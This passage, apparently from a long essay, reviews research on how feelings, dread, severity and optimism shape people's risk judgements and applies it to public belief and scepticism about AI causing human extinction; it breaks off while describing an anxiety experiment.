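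Efendić and colleagues offer two explanations. Low benefits may be too dull to change people's feelings, whereas talk of radioactive waste changes them easily. Or people may sense that society wouldn't tolerate a technology that was both useless and dangerous, and so infer that a useless one is probably safe. If the second explanation is right, people are reasoning about the world at least some of the time, and their reasoning can cancel out the effect of their feelings.

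Neither team measured how people felt about the technologies before and after reading. They knew what information people had read and how they then rated the technologies, and inferred that a feeling connected the two. Efendić and colleagues say that their results don't establish this, and that a more cognitive process could produce the same pattern. They also wonder whether people read "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". If so, the two scales measure nearly the same thing, and we would expect the ratings to move together. The experiments are strong evidence that praise for a technology's benefits lowers its perceived risk, but weaker evidence that affect is the reason.

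### Feelings against remembered examples

Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), in *How Do People Judge Risks*, were the first to compare the affect and availability heuristics directly. They showed 33 Swiss students every pair from a list of 24 cancers and asked which of the two killed more people each year. The students also reported how many deaths from each cancer they could recall among family, friends and acquaintances, and rated each cancer on 12 scales related to dread. Where both heuristics could be applied, recalled deaths predicted 74% of the choices and dread ratings predicted 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

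Feelings predicted the students' answers better when the question was less statistical. When the students said how much public money the government should spend to prevent a single death from each cancer, dread predicted 62% of the comparisons and recall 60%. In a second study, with 41 causes of death ranging from lightning to heart disease, recall was slightly better than dread at predicting which cause students thought killed more people. The two were about equally good at predicting which cause they thought carried a higher risk of dying.

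Correlations like these don't show what causes what, so Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk?*, manipulated both memory and affect. He asked 143 Americans about 11 causes of death, including breast cancer, homicide and car accidents. For each cause, they were randomly assigned to think of either two or eight people they knew of who had died that way and, separately, to see or not see a picture, such as a photograph of a car crash. They then estimated how many people die from that cause in the United States each year.

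Asking for eight examples raised the median estimate from 25,000 deaths to 30,000. The pictures had no significant effect, but they had little chance to, because they barely changed how people felt. On a scale from 0 (unpleasant) to 100 (pleasant), feelings averaged 18.5 without a picture and 17.4 with one. People already feel bad about stomach cancer, and a photograph of it can't make them feel much worse. The memory manipulation also had problems. In 63% of cases people couldn't think of anyone, and being told to think of eight may have suggested that such deaths were common.

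Both studies used only causes of death, so they could compare strong dislike only with mild dislike. They couldn't test how people judge the risks of things they like, which for many people include some technologies.

People also can't judge the risk of extinction by recalling deaths, because nobody knows anyone who has died in one. Pachur and colleagues found some evidence that people turn to their feelings in such cases. About a third of their students were best described by a rule of comparing recalled deaths first and using dread only if that comparison didn't decide the answer. However, Efendić looked separately at the judgements for which people could recall no deaths and found that neither the pictures nor the recall instructions made a difference. It is still unclear whether people rely on feelings instead when they can't recall any deaths.

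### Mood, fear and anger

A feeling can affect judgements about things unrelated to its cause. In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a short newspaper-style report of a tragic event and then estimate how often various causes of death occur. The report raised estimates for many risks, and raised them as much for unrelated risks as for ones similar to the event. A happy story lowered them by a comparable amount. These were estimates of frequency, so feelings can change a numerical belief under some conditions, even though Efendić's pictures did not.

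The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner showed in 2000 and 2001 that fear and anger, though both unpleasant, affect judgments of risk differently. Fearful people made pessimistic estimates, while angry people made optimistic ones, closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. The generalization suggested by Johnson and Tversky's result, that bad feelings make the world seem more dangerous, is therefore too simple.

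Lerner and Keltner attribute the difference to how each emotion makes people see a situation. Fear comes with a sense that events are uncertain and outside one's control, while anger comes with a sense that one knows what happened, that somebody is to blame, and that something can be done about it. People carry these impressions over to the next thing they judge, and a future that seems predictable and controllable also seems safer. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, Lerner and other colleagues also found, in a national sample of Americans, that fear raised estimates of risk and anger lowered them.

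The affect heuristic can't explain why fear and anger have different effects on judgments of risk, because it is based only on whether a feeling is good or bad. To predict someone's judgment of risk, it helps to know which bad feeling they have.

### Liking AI as an explanation of scepticism

None of these experiments included AI, but the heuristic implies a fairly clear prediction, which is that people will judge AI's risk by how they feel about the technology. A retired nurse who enjoys planning her garden with a chatbot should therefore rate the risk as low. She needn't have imagined everyone dying, and she has no fear to suppress or avoid. This could explain her scepticism, whereas a threat to her career could not, because she is retired. Wiggins's remark about AI feeling like a handy tool is essentially the same explanation.

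Liking also explains why people disagree better than fear does. Feelings about AI vary a great deal, whereas almost everyone feels bad about human extinction, so that feeling doesn't distinguish believers from sceptics very well unless some people feel it much more strongly than others. The heuristic also applies to people who are alarmed by AI. Someone who finds chatbots creepy should rate AI as risky, and might accept an argument that it could cause extinction as uncritically as the nurse rejects it.

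The effect of disliking a hazard may depend on whether the dislike comes from anger or fear. The affect heuristic predicts that an illustrator who is furious that AI companies trained their systems on her work will think AI dangerous, because she dislikes it. But Lerner and Keltner's results suggest that she will be less pessimistic than someone who is frightened of it. She might see AI as the work of identifiable people whom a court could stop, and regard talk of extinction as advertising.

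If fear of the outcome causes disbelief in AI extinction, the people most frightened by the scenario should be the most inclined to reject it, however they feel about chatbots. If liking causes the disbelief, users who like chatbots should be sceptical whether or not the scenario frightens them. An experimenter could test the liking explanation by having people read about AI's uses in medicine, with nothing about safety, and then rate AI's risks. Going by the replication, the passage should lower their risk ratings. A passage saying that AI is less useful than its makers claim probably wouldn't raise them.

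People may come to like AI just by being around it. Slovic describes research, begun by the psychologist Robert Zajonc, in which people came to prefer faces, nonsense phrases and Chinese characters because they had seen them repeatedly. A review of work published up to 1987 covered more than 200 such experiments. If chatbots have the same effect, using one every day would make AI seem safer without teaching the user anything about whether people could control a much more powerful system. But daily use also provides some evidence, such as how often the chatbot makes mistakes, so a drop in perceived risk among regular users wouldn't be enough to show that affect was responsible.

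The affect heuristic explains some sceptics' views poorly. Many arguments for AI extinction assume that AI will become extremely capable, and a system capable enough to cure most diseases might also be capable enough to kill everyone. People who accept this should rate both the benefits and the risks as high, while people who think AI is overhyped should rate both as low. Across these two groups, perceived risk and benefit rise together, whereas the affect heuristic predicts that one falls as the other rises. Liking AI may help to explain why enthusiasts are unworried, but it can't explain the scepticism of someone who finds AI useless and irritating.

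It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to people's beliefs about how likely an event is. In the experiments on liking, people rated how "risky" a technology was, and the students in Pachur's study relied less on their feelings when asked how many people die. A German survey reported the correlation between the perceived risks and benefits of AI, but people who call AI risky or safe may be thinking of something quite different from the chance that it will kill everyone.

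## Why a high risk rating is not a belief that disaster will happen

Dread could change what people say about a hazard by raising perceived risk, the money or effort they would spend to avoid the hazard, or how likely they think the disaster is. The sceptics' reply to the fear explanation requires dread to make people think the disaster is more likely, because the charge against the sceptics is about what they believe. Most of the research on dread measured perceived risk instead.

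Suppose Maria and Tom each rate the risk of AI as 6 out of 7. Maria thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone this century. Tom thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000, but he multiplies it by eight billion people, gets 800,000 expected deaths, and decides that this is a very large risk. A researcher who sees only their ratings can't tell that their beliefs differ. If a frightening film then raises Tom's rating to 7, he may still think the chance is 1 in 10,000. Tom might also sign a petition to ban advanced AI while Maria, despite thinking extinction is more likely, doesn't bother because she thinks a ban would fail.

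### What Germans expect from AI and what they find risky

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked about expectation and risk separately. They surveyed 1,100 people who resembled the German population in age, gender, education and employment. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI will do or be in ten years, so about 230 people rated each one.

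For each statement, people chose one of six points between "will not happen" and "will happen". They used similar scales to rate how risky the development would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it was positive or negative overall, which Brauner and colleagues call its value. They also rated harm to society, but these answers correlated so closely with those on personal risk (0.93) that the researchers left them out of the analysis.

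They converted the six points to a scale from −100% to +100%, with possible answers of −100, −60, −20, +20, +60 and +100. Despite the percentage signs, these numbers are not probabilities. An expectation score of +18%, for example, means that the average answer was slightly on the "will happen" side.

| In ten years, AI... | Expectation | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| independently drives automobiles | +69% | +36% | +22% | +4% |
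| is misused by criminals | +68% | +68% | −27% | −66% |
| escapes human control | +18% | +57% | −24% | −46% |
| is humorous | −18% | −23% | −7% | +10% |
| destroys humanity | −20% | +42% | −29% | −43% |
| acts as a judge in legal cases | −29% | +65% | −26% | −43% |
| decides about our death | −33% | +51% | −43% | −51% |

Criminal misuse got the highest risk rating of all 71 statements and the second-highest expectation score. But people also gave high risk ratings to things they didn't expect. They doubted that AI would decide about people's deaths or act as a judge, but considered both quite risky. They thought AI was about as unlikely to destroy humanity as to be humorous, but rated destroying humanity 65 points riskier.

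Across the 71 statements, risk had a correlation of −0.800 with value and a statistically insignificant correlation of 0.150 with expectation. People tended to view the developments they considered riskier more negatively, but were hardly more likely to expect them. This fits the affect heuristic, because rating something as positive or negative is close to reporting affect directly. It also suggests that in this survey "high-risk" meant something closer to "bad" than to "probable".

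Riskier statements did not have visibly higher or lower expectation scores. This counts against the view that people generally refuse to believe in frightening developments, and also against the view that they generally find such developments more likely. Expectation was even less related to value (0.054) than to risk.

The correlation of 0.150 is much weaker evidence against a modest effect in either direction, because with only 71 statements it is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.09 to 0.37. People also have ordinary reasons for expecting some of these developments more than others, such as knowing that criminals already misuse technology and that courts still employ human judges. Fear could have raised or lowered the score for "destroys humanity" by 20 points, and the differences among the other statements would have hidden the change.

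The result is slightly different when people are compared instead of statements. Brauner and colleagues averaged each person's ratings over the 15 statements they saw, and people with higher average expectations also gave somewhat higher average risk ratings. The correlation was 0.212, so differences in one account for less than 5% of the variation in the other. Those averages mix alarming statements with pleasant ones, such as AI improving people's health. Someone who thinks AI will soon be very powerful might therefore expect most of the developments on the list and also consider AI riskier, even if they aren't afraid of it. The correlation can't show whether the people most frightened of extinction think it more likely than others do.

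The ratings for "destroys humanity" don't show which side is right, though both might cite them. A proponent of the fear explanation could point out that people leaned towards "will not happen", but people who had seen no good reason to expect extinction within ten years would lean the same way, as would someone who expected it in 30 years. The survey also came before the public argument of September 2026, so expectations may have changed since.

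People gave 27 of the other 70 statements, including "independently writes news", higher risk ratings than the destruction of humanity, so they can't have been rating only how bad each outcome would be. This is awkward for sceptics who say that dread makes hazards seem riskier. Perhaps people rated extinction lower because it seemed unlikely, but they didn't do the same for AI judges, which seemed even less likely. Some may have found the extinction statement too much like science fiction to take seriously. Brauner and colleagues concede that we can learn little about people's reasons from quick ratings of so many statements.

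### Paying to avoid an electric shock

An experimenter can separate people's choices from their beliefs about how likely an outcome is by telling them the probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous" electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Other people answered the same question about a chance of losing $20. Some heard that the chance was 1% and others that it was 99%.

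People who faced losing $20 would typically pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the typical prices were $7 and $10. If the price rose in proportion to the probability, people would pay only about 10 cents to avoid a 1% chance of the shock. The actual price was about 70 times that. People also overpaid to avoid a small chance of losing money, but only by a factor of five or six.

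At a 1% chance, people would pay seven times as much to avoid the shock as to avoid the fine, but at 99% they would pay less to avoid the shock. Disliking shocks more than fines can't explain this reversal. The probability mattered less to people when they faced a shock than when they faced a fine.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this pattern probability neglect. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argues that when people feel strong emotions about an outcome, they focus on how bad it is and think too little about how likely it is. He distinguishes this from the availability heuristic, because someone who neglects probability may know how likely the outcome is but hardly use that knowledge. Sunstein describes people who refuse to fly after a suspected terrorist attack even though they acknowledge that the risk is tiny. Some of them stay home to avoid the anxiety they expect to feel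 on the plane, which requires no false belief about crashes.

Sunstein also reviews other studies in which people's feelings and ratings depended little on probability. In one set of experiments, people waited through a countdown for a possible electric shock. Their bodies reacted more when the possible shock was stronger, but the probability of getting it made no difference. In another study, people offered less for investments that were more likely to lose money, but their reported worry barely changed with the odds.

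Peter Sandman and colleagues compared nuclear waste with radon, a natural radioactive gas that can build up in houses. At the same stated risk, people who read about nuclear waste reported a much greater threat and were much keener to act than people who read about radon. Switching from radon to nuclear waste had about as much effect as raising the stated risk 4,000-fold. People may have doubted the figure for nuclear waste more than the one for radon, so the study doesn't prove that both groups thought harm was equally likely. But it shows that people can rate two threats very differently even when they are given the same probability for both.

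Sunstein also ran his own experiment, asking 83 law students for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Half read only that the risk was of cancer, and the rest read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful".

| Description of the cancer | Average price at a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Average price at a risk of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
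| Plain | $71 | $194 |
| Gruesome | $133 | $241 |

A tenfold increase in risk raised the average amount students would pay to avoid it by 173% with the plain description and by 81% with the gruesome one. Sunstein predicted a smaller increase with the gruesome description, but the difference was not statistically significant, and with about 20 students in each group it could easily be chance. More clearly, neither group would pay close to ten times as much to avoid ten times the risk. Sunstein cites many studies in which people are insensitive to differences between small probabilities even without strong emotion, probably because 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 both seem small.

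The role of emotion is therefore the least certain part of the idea, and a large replication has made it less certain still. In another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% preferred the kiss, and when they had only a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated this with 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2* and found a tiny difference in the opposite direction, with 51% preferring the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely. They didn't retest the prices people would pay to avoid a shock, so the failure doesn't refute that result, but it weakens the general theory that both experiments supported.

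The shock prices can also be explained without fear. *Valuing Money and Things* (McGraw, Shafir and Todorov, 2010) points out that an amount of money is already a number, which people can easily combine with a probability. One per cent of $20 is 20 cents, but it is hard to say what one per cent of an electric shock is worth. People may give similar prices for a 1% and a 99% chance of a shock because they don't know how to do the calculation. Extinction is even harder to put a number on than a shock, so the same difficulty should affect choices about AI, whether or not people are afraid.

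Whatever the cause, the prices are poor evidence of how likely people think the harm is. Someone who pays $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock hasn't shown that they think a shock is likely. Similarly, a voter who wants to halt AI development might put the chance of extinction at 1% or at 50%. If voters neglect probability, those who say 1% and those who say 50% could want a halt about equally strongly.

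Neglecting probability can also lead people to do nothing. Sunstein cites insurance experiments in which people treated a risk below some threshold as zero and paid little or nothing to cover it, but paid far more than the expected loss once the risk seemed real. A person who ignores AI extinction may have dismissed it as not worth thinking about, without ever considering its probability and finding it low.

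### Driving after September 11

The best-known study of dread and behaviour outside the laboratory concerns the attacks of September 11, 2001. Sunstein's *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003) applies his idea to the attacks and argues that terrorists can exploit people's inattention to probability. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer looked for the effects in traffic records.

*Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) defines "dread risk" more narrowly than Slovic's work suggests, as a low-probability, high-damage event that kills many people at one time. By this definition, the tens of thousands of Americans who die each year from preventable hospital errors are not victims of a dread risk, because they die one at a time. The definition also requires a low probability, whereas a hazard can score high on Slovic's dread factor however likely a disaster is. If Maria is right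 about AI, extinction is too probable to count as a dread risk in Gigerenzer's sense.

He hypothesized that Americans would fly less after the attacks, that some of them would drive instead, and that more people would die on the roads as a result. The drop in flying was easy to confirm. Passenger miles on US airlines in October, November and December 2001 were 20%, 17% and 12% lower than in the same months of 2000.

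No record exists of who drove instead of flying, so Gigerenzer used the total distance driven. In the eight months before the September 11 attacks, Americans drove 0.9% more than in the same months of the previous year. The year-on-year increase was 2.8% in the last three months of 2001 and stayed at about 3% until September 2002, then fell to 0.5%. On rural interstate highways, where people do much of their long-distance driving, the increase went from 1% before the attacks to 5.2% just after them.

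Fatal crashes followed the same pattern. Gigerenzer took the monthly averages for 1996 to 2000 as his baseline and added nine crashes a month, because early 2001 had been slightly worse than average. The 12 months from October 2001 had 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that is about 1,595 extra deaths, six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes.

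Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, tested the effect while controlling for time trends, weather and road conditions. They attribute 327 driving deaths a month in late 2001, and as many as 2,300 in all, to travellers' response to the attacks. Gigerenzer's figures for the last three months of 2001 come to about 112 deaths a month. Both analyses found extra driving deaths, but their monthly estimates differ by a factor of nearly three, so the exact toll is uncertain.

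In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (López-Rousseau, 2005) reports that Spaniards then avoided trains, as Americans had avoided planes after 9/11, but highway traffic fell and fatal road accidents did not increase. Gigerenzer suggests that Spain had less of a car culture and better public transport, and that decades of terrorism had made an attack less of a shock. The behaviour of frightened people evidently depends on the alternatives they have, which is another reason not to infer their beliefs from it.

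None of these studies asked travellers how likely they thought another attack was. Some people probably raised their estimates, which would have been reasonable, since they had just learned that terrorists could hijack four planes in one morning. Others may have kept the same estimate but found the thought of flying unbearable. New security checks also made flying slower, so some people who felt no fear may have driven to save time.

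Gigerenzer cites a calculation that driving 12 miles is about as dangerous as taking one non-stop flight, so a 600-mile drive is about as dangerous as 50 flights. A traveller who knew this would have considered driving safer only if they thought flying was 50 times more dangerous than its record shows. But few people know it, and those who chose to drive may never have compared the two risks, so their choice doesn't show that they thought flying was anywhere near that dangerous.

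## Whether a worse outcome seems more likely

The travellers who avoided flying in 2001 had new evidence as well as new fears. An experimenter can separate the two by giving everyone the same evidence about how likely an outcome is and changing only how bad it would be. If people then judge the worse outcome more likely, they show a severity effect. The sceptics' reply depends on something like this effect.

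### Poisonous apples and sour apples

*Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) found a severity effect using pictures of an apple orchard. Harris's doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* (2009), describes the experiments most fully. Each picture was a grid of 2,236 cells representing trees, with grey cells for good apples and yellow cells for bad ones, scattered at random. One group read that the bad apples were sour. The other read that a pesticide had made them fatally poisonous, and that the farmer's young daughter often picked apples there despite his warnings.

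Everyone then estimated the chance that the daughter would get a bad apple if she picked one at random. The correct answer was the share of yellow cells, which was the same for both groups. Each grid was too large to count quickly, so people had to judge by eye, and their estimates could be biased. Each person saw three grids, with under 5%, about 50% and over 90% of the cells yellow.

People who read about poison gave higher estimates on all three grids. This surprised the researchers, since the story was plainly invented and had nothing to do with the participants. They repeated the experiment and got the same result. They found it again in a third experiment with new colours and more closely matched stories, in which the farmer also worried about his daughter eating a sour apple. But the effect was small. Severity accounted for 9% of the variation between people in the first experiment,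 4% in the second and 2% in the third.

### A container of poison and a £5 note

Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, asked 389 Americans to imagine a container falling from the air onto an area crossed by underground watercourses. It was equally likely to land anywhere in the area, and if it landed on a watercourse, its contents would enter a city's drinking water. Some people read that it held chemicals that would kill thousands, and others that it held harmless organic material that would very slightly change the water's taste.

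The same people estimated the chance of rolling at least two sixes in four throws of a die. In the unpleasant version, two sixes meant losing $100 found in the street to a rich, rude stranger. Across the two scenarios, people gave higher estimates when the outcome was worse, and severity accounted for about 2.5% of the variation in estimates. Whether the harm would fall on them or somebody else made no detectable difference.

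People may react differently to real losses, so the researchers also ran a game with 200 people at University College London. A bag held six counters, one red, and a player would draw four times, putting the counter back after each draw. In one version, a player who drew the red counter at least once would lose £5, while in the other the draw had no consequences. On average, people put the chance of drawing red at least once at 45.7% when they could lose money and 37.2% when they couldn't.

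The chance of avoiding the red counter on each draw is 5/6, so the chance of drawing it at least once in four draws is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52%. Both groups guessed too low, and the group with money at stake was closer to the truth. In the dice scenario, the true chance was 13% and the average estimate was 23%, so higher guesses were usually less accurate. We can't tell from a severity effect alone whether people overestimate the danger.

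The £5 game also had a problem because people about to play reported being no more affected by the outcome than people judging someone else's chances. Many players tried to hand back the £5 after winning it. Harris and colleagues therefore ran the game again, putting the note in an envelope with a form that said it now belonged to the participant. Among 189 people who had understood the set-up, the general severity effect did not recur, but people who could lose their own £5 gave higher estimates than people judging another player's loss. The researchers think the results of the two experiments probably differed by chance. If so, the severity effect is small enough for an experiment with about 200 people to miss it.

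Even an effect as large as the 8.5 percentage points in the first £5 game would do little to explain why one person puts the chance of AI extinction at 50% and another at 1%. It could still matter a great deal to someone who would otherwise say 1%, but these experiments didn't test probabilities that low. On the grid with under 5% yellow cells, people put the chance of even a sour apple at 13% on average.

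### Why people might shade their estimates upward

The researchers' explanation is that underestimating a danger often does more harm than overestimating it. Harris gives the example of someone whose colleague has gone into hospital with meningitis. If they underestimate their own chance of catching it, they may ignore the first symptoms and get treatment too late, whereas overestimating it leads to worry and an unnecessary check-up. With a cold, neither mistake matters much. People know that their estimates are uncertain, so they shift them, consciously or not, towards the less harmful mistake.

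Standard decision theory keeps the probability of an outcome separate from its badness. Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain, getting wet is a loss of 100 points, and carrying an umbrella is a loss of 10. Going without the umbrella loses 30 points on average, so it is better to take it, even for someone who still believes the chance of rain is 30%. Someone who also raised the 30% because getting wet is unpleasant would be counting the unpleasantness twice.

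People might also adjust only the number they report, without changing what they believe. Harris thinks the belief itself probably changes, and cites an experiment in which people bargained over a used truck. They privately wrote down estimates of the other side's limit, and these were biased even though the other side would never see them. When participants learned the true limits, some decided that their opponents were lying.

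Evidence from weather forecasters suggests that people can also report a severe outcome as more likely than they believe it is. In *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024) ran two studies with a total of 363 weather professionals in Southeast Asia. The forecasters saw the numerical chance of an impact from bad weather and issued a warning that included a likelihood category, from "very low" to "high". They tended to choose higher categories for severe impacts than for minor ones with the same stated chance. Since they had seen the number, they may have believed it and chosen a stronger warning to make sure that people acted.

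The pilot study found the effect in the Philippines but not in Indonesia. The main study found the reverse in those two countries, and it also found the effect in Vietnam but not in Malaysia. When Liefgreen and colleagues used the forecasters' own ratings of each impact's severity, they found the effect in all four countries. People who warn the public about AI have a similar reason to err on the high side, so they could be stating a higher probability of extinction than they believe.

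### Dangers that nobody can prevent

If people overestimate dangers because underestimating them is harmful, they should do so only when somebody could act on the estimate. Harris came to this idea after two failed experiments, which the thesis reports but the published paper leaves out. In both, a bomber running out of fuel had to release its bomb, and people used a map to judge the chance that it would miss a river and explode on land. For some the land was a densely populated city and for others it was empty fields, but the estimates were no higher for the city. In this story it was too late to prevent the disaster, whereas the farmer could still keep his daughter out of the orchard.

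To test the idea, Harris returned to the poisonous apples scenario and varied what the farmer could do. In one version, the farmer had no feasible way left to protect his daughter. In the other, he wanted the estimate to help him decide whether to put up an electric fence, which might itself hurt her. People gave higher estimates when he could still act, except on the grid where nearly all the trees were poisonous.

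In another experiment, debris from air force training flights could fall on a crowded town or a wasteland. People gave higher probability estimates for the town when the air force was still considering the site, but not when it had nowhere else to train. However, the effect of severity did not differ significantly between the two versions, so this is weak evidence that control matters.

The table compares the experiments that varied how bad the outcome was.

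| Scenario | Worse or milder outcome | People analysed | Could anyone still act? | Higher estimates for the worse outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard, three experiments | Poisonous or sour apple | 73, 100 and 227 | Probably | Yes, in all three |
| Bomber, two experiments | Bomb hits a city or fields | 61 and 110 | No | No |
| Debris, site under consideration | Hits a town or wasteland | 205 across both debris versions | Yes | Yes |
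| Debris, only site available | Hits a town or wasteland | As above | No | No |
| Container and dice | Mass poisoning or an odd taste; losing $100 or nothing | 389 | Unclear | Yes |
| First £5 game | Losing £5 or nothing | 200 | No | Yes |
| Second £5 game | Losing £5 or nothing | 189 | No | Not in general |

The later experiments make it less certain that control is necessary. The falling container is much like the falling bomb, but severity raised estimates for one and not the other. Perhaps people imagined that somebody could still call off the drop or warn the city. The first £5 game is harder to explain this way, because nobody could influence which counter came out of the bag.

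Harris also uses the findings on control to argue that fear doesn't cause the severity effect. A child's poisoning is just as frightening when her father has run out of options, and fear usually accompanies a lack of control. If fear raised people's estimates, the estimates should have been higher when the father was helpless, but they were lower. This counts against the sceptics' reply, which depends on fear raising credence. The argument isn't conclusive, because nobody measured how frightened the participants were.

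If control does matter, the severity effect should depend on what people think they can do about AI. A minister with the power to delay a dangerous system has a lot to lose by underestimating the danger, so she should lean toward a higher estimate. The retired nurse may think nothing she does will make any difference. If she wrongly dismisses the danger, she will die with everyone else, as she would have anyway, but if she wrongly believes in it, she may spend her savings too soon and lose sleep. Overestimating is the worse mistake for her, so the same explanation suggests she would lean toward a lower estimate.

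None of these experiments tested that prediction, and the nurse could decide that her vote matters after all. But if the explanation is right, sceptics can't assume that the badness of extinction makes everyone think it more likely. It might make people who feel powerless think it less likely, even if they aren't frightened.

### The belief that people are optimistic about bad events

Many psychologists would find a severity effect surprising, because they think people generally expect bad things to happen to others rather than to themselves. Most of the evidence for this view comes from a method that Neil Weinstein introduced in 1980. People compare their own chance of, say, getting heart disease with that of the average person of their age and sex, on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). Any individual may be right to choose a negative number, but a group's answers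 should average zero. For bad events the average is usually below zero, which psychologists took as evidence of unrealistic optimism.

In 2011, Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued that unbiased people could produce the same result. Their example was lung cancer, which about 6% of people in the UK get. If 100 people knew their own futures, the six who would get lung cancer would answer +3, and the other 94 might answer only −1. The average would be (6 × 3 − 94 × 1) / 100 = −0.76, so the group would look optimistic although everyone had answered accurately. For the average to be zero, the six would have to answer above +15, but the scale stops at +3. People who know only a little about their own risk, such as whether the disease runs in their family, can produce a weaker version of this pattern.

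Rare good events can help distinguish optimism from this statistical artefact. Optimists should think such events more likely to happen to them than to the average person, whereas the artefact makes the group's average negative again. Harris and colleagues found that people rated rare good events as less likely to happen to them, which at face value would be pessimism. The answers depended mainly on people's estimates of how common each event was. Once the researchers accounted for those estimates, how much people wanted the event made no difference.

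They also tested optimism without using the comparison scale. Students saw a grid of hospital beds, some of which carried an often fatal infection. Some students estimated their own chance of being put in an infected bed, and others estimated the chance for a student called Sarah. The estimates didn't differ significantly, and students' estimates of their own risk were, if anything, slightly higher.

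Weinstein and others replied in 2013 that the artefacts have little influence in practice and affect only studies that use the comparative method. Harris and colleagues agree that their criticism applies only to that method, but point out that most research on optimism uses it.

Researchers also dispute whether people discount bad news. In a typical experiment, people estimate their own chance of some misfortune, learn how common it is, and then estimate again. The neuroscientist Tali Sharot and others have reported that people revise their estimates more after unexpectedly good news than after unexpectedly bad news. Critics, including Harris and Hahn, reply that unbiased people could also produce this pattern, for similar statistical reasons.

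The source of the news may also matter. *Authority Brings Responsibility* (2022) describes an experiment in which people received feedback supporting or discrediting pseudoscientific health claims. They gave more weight to the supporting feedback, which the researchers treated as the good news, when it came from doctors, but not when it came from other participants or a random number generator.

People can also avoid bad news. *Hedonism as a motive for information search* (2023) examines whether people choose sources with cheerful predictions because they enjoy them, even if they don't think those sources are more accurate. The experiments with grids and counters can't detect this bias because they give everyone the evidence. Someone who never reads about AI risk could still judge the little they know fairly.

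If people are generally optimistic, wanting something to happen should make it seem more likely. Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl examined this in a 2007 meta-analysis, which combined the results of earlier studies. According to Harris, they concluded there is little evidence that wanting an outcome directly biases estimates of its probability. In one set of experiments by Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu, people rated good outcomes as more probable than neutral ones in only about 30% of roughly 1,300 judgements.

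People do look optimistic when they have to guess what will happen instead of giving a probability. For example, they are more likely to predict that they will draw a marked card from a deck if a marked card wins them something. Windschitl and colleagues argue that these people know they are making a hopeful guess, and that their sense of the odds stays realistic. Someone who says "we'll be fine" about AI could be doing the same. But most of this research is about outcomes people want, so it is only indirect evidence about outcomes they fear. In some experiments, people also gave lower probabilities to outcomes that would hurt them.

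### Believing warnings more readily than good news

Most people learn about AI extinction from other people's claims. Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, argue that the unequal consequences of mistakes should make people more likely to believe claims about hazards than claims about benefits. Ignoring a true warning that a plant is poisonous can be fatal, while believing a false one means only missing a meal. With claims about benefits, neither mistake is consistently worse.

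The researchers took ten facts and wrote two versions of each, one emphasizing a hazard and the other a benefit. For example, one version might give the percentage of people harmed by an activity, and the other the percentage who enjoy its benefits unharmed. Each participant saw only one version of each fact, presented as a news item, and rated it from 1 (not at all true) to 7 (totally true). The hazard versions averaged 4.74 and the benefit versions 4.34 in a sample of 202 Americans, and 4.59 and 4.16 in a second sample of 977. The psychologist Benjamin Hilbig had already found similar results in Germany.

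Samore, Fessler and colleagues (2018), in *Electoral fortunes reverse, mindsets do not*, found the same tendency in two more American samples, of 449 and 436 people. Their evidence is less clear because they used different claims for hazards and benefits, and the hazards may simply have been more plausible. One hazard was that kale contains a toxic metal, and one benefit was that carrots significantly improve eyesight. The scores also combined how true people thought a claim was with how large they thought the hazard or benefit was, so they don't measure belief alone.

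*Do Human Assertions Really Adhere Strictly to Norms* (2024) also reports that the odds of people accepting a statement as factual were nearly three times as high if it was threatening. False warnings seem to spread well too. Fessler and colleagues had students classify 220 urban legends, and the students identified hazards in them about three times as often as benefits.

These results make it unlikely that people generally reject claims because they are alarming. But the typical claim was about an everyday danger, and a reader who believed that kale was toxic could just stop eating it. Someone who believes that AI may kill everyone has no such easy precaution. If people readily believe warnings because they are usually easy to heed, they may be less willing to believe this one.

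## When fear does lead people to disbelieve

The best experimental evidence for the fear explanation involves threats that people could not prevent. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, ran five experiments with 1,714 people and found that those facing an electric shock or a loss of money were worse at recognizing signs that it might be coming. They attribute this to wishful thinking, which means judging an unpleasant outcome less likely because believing in it would be unpleasant.

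### Shocks, losses and striped patches

In the first experiment, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory received shocks to one wrist. The researchers adjusted the current until each participant rated the pain between 7 and 9 out of 10 three times in a row. Participants then saw a patch of tilted stripes for 0.15 seconds and had to say whether it leaned left or right.

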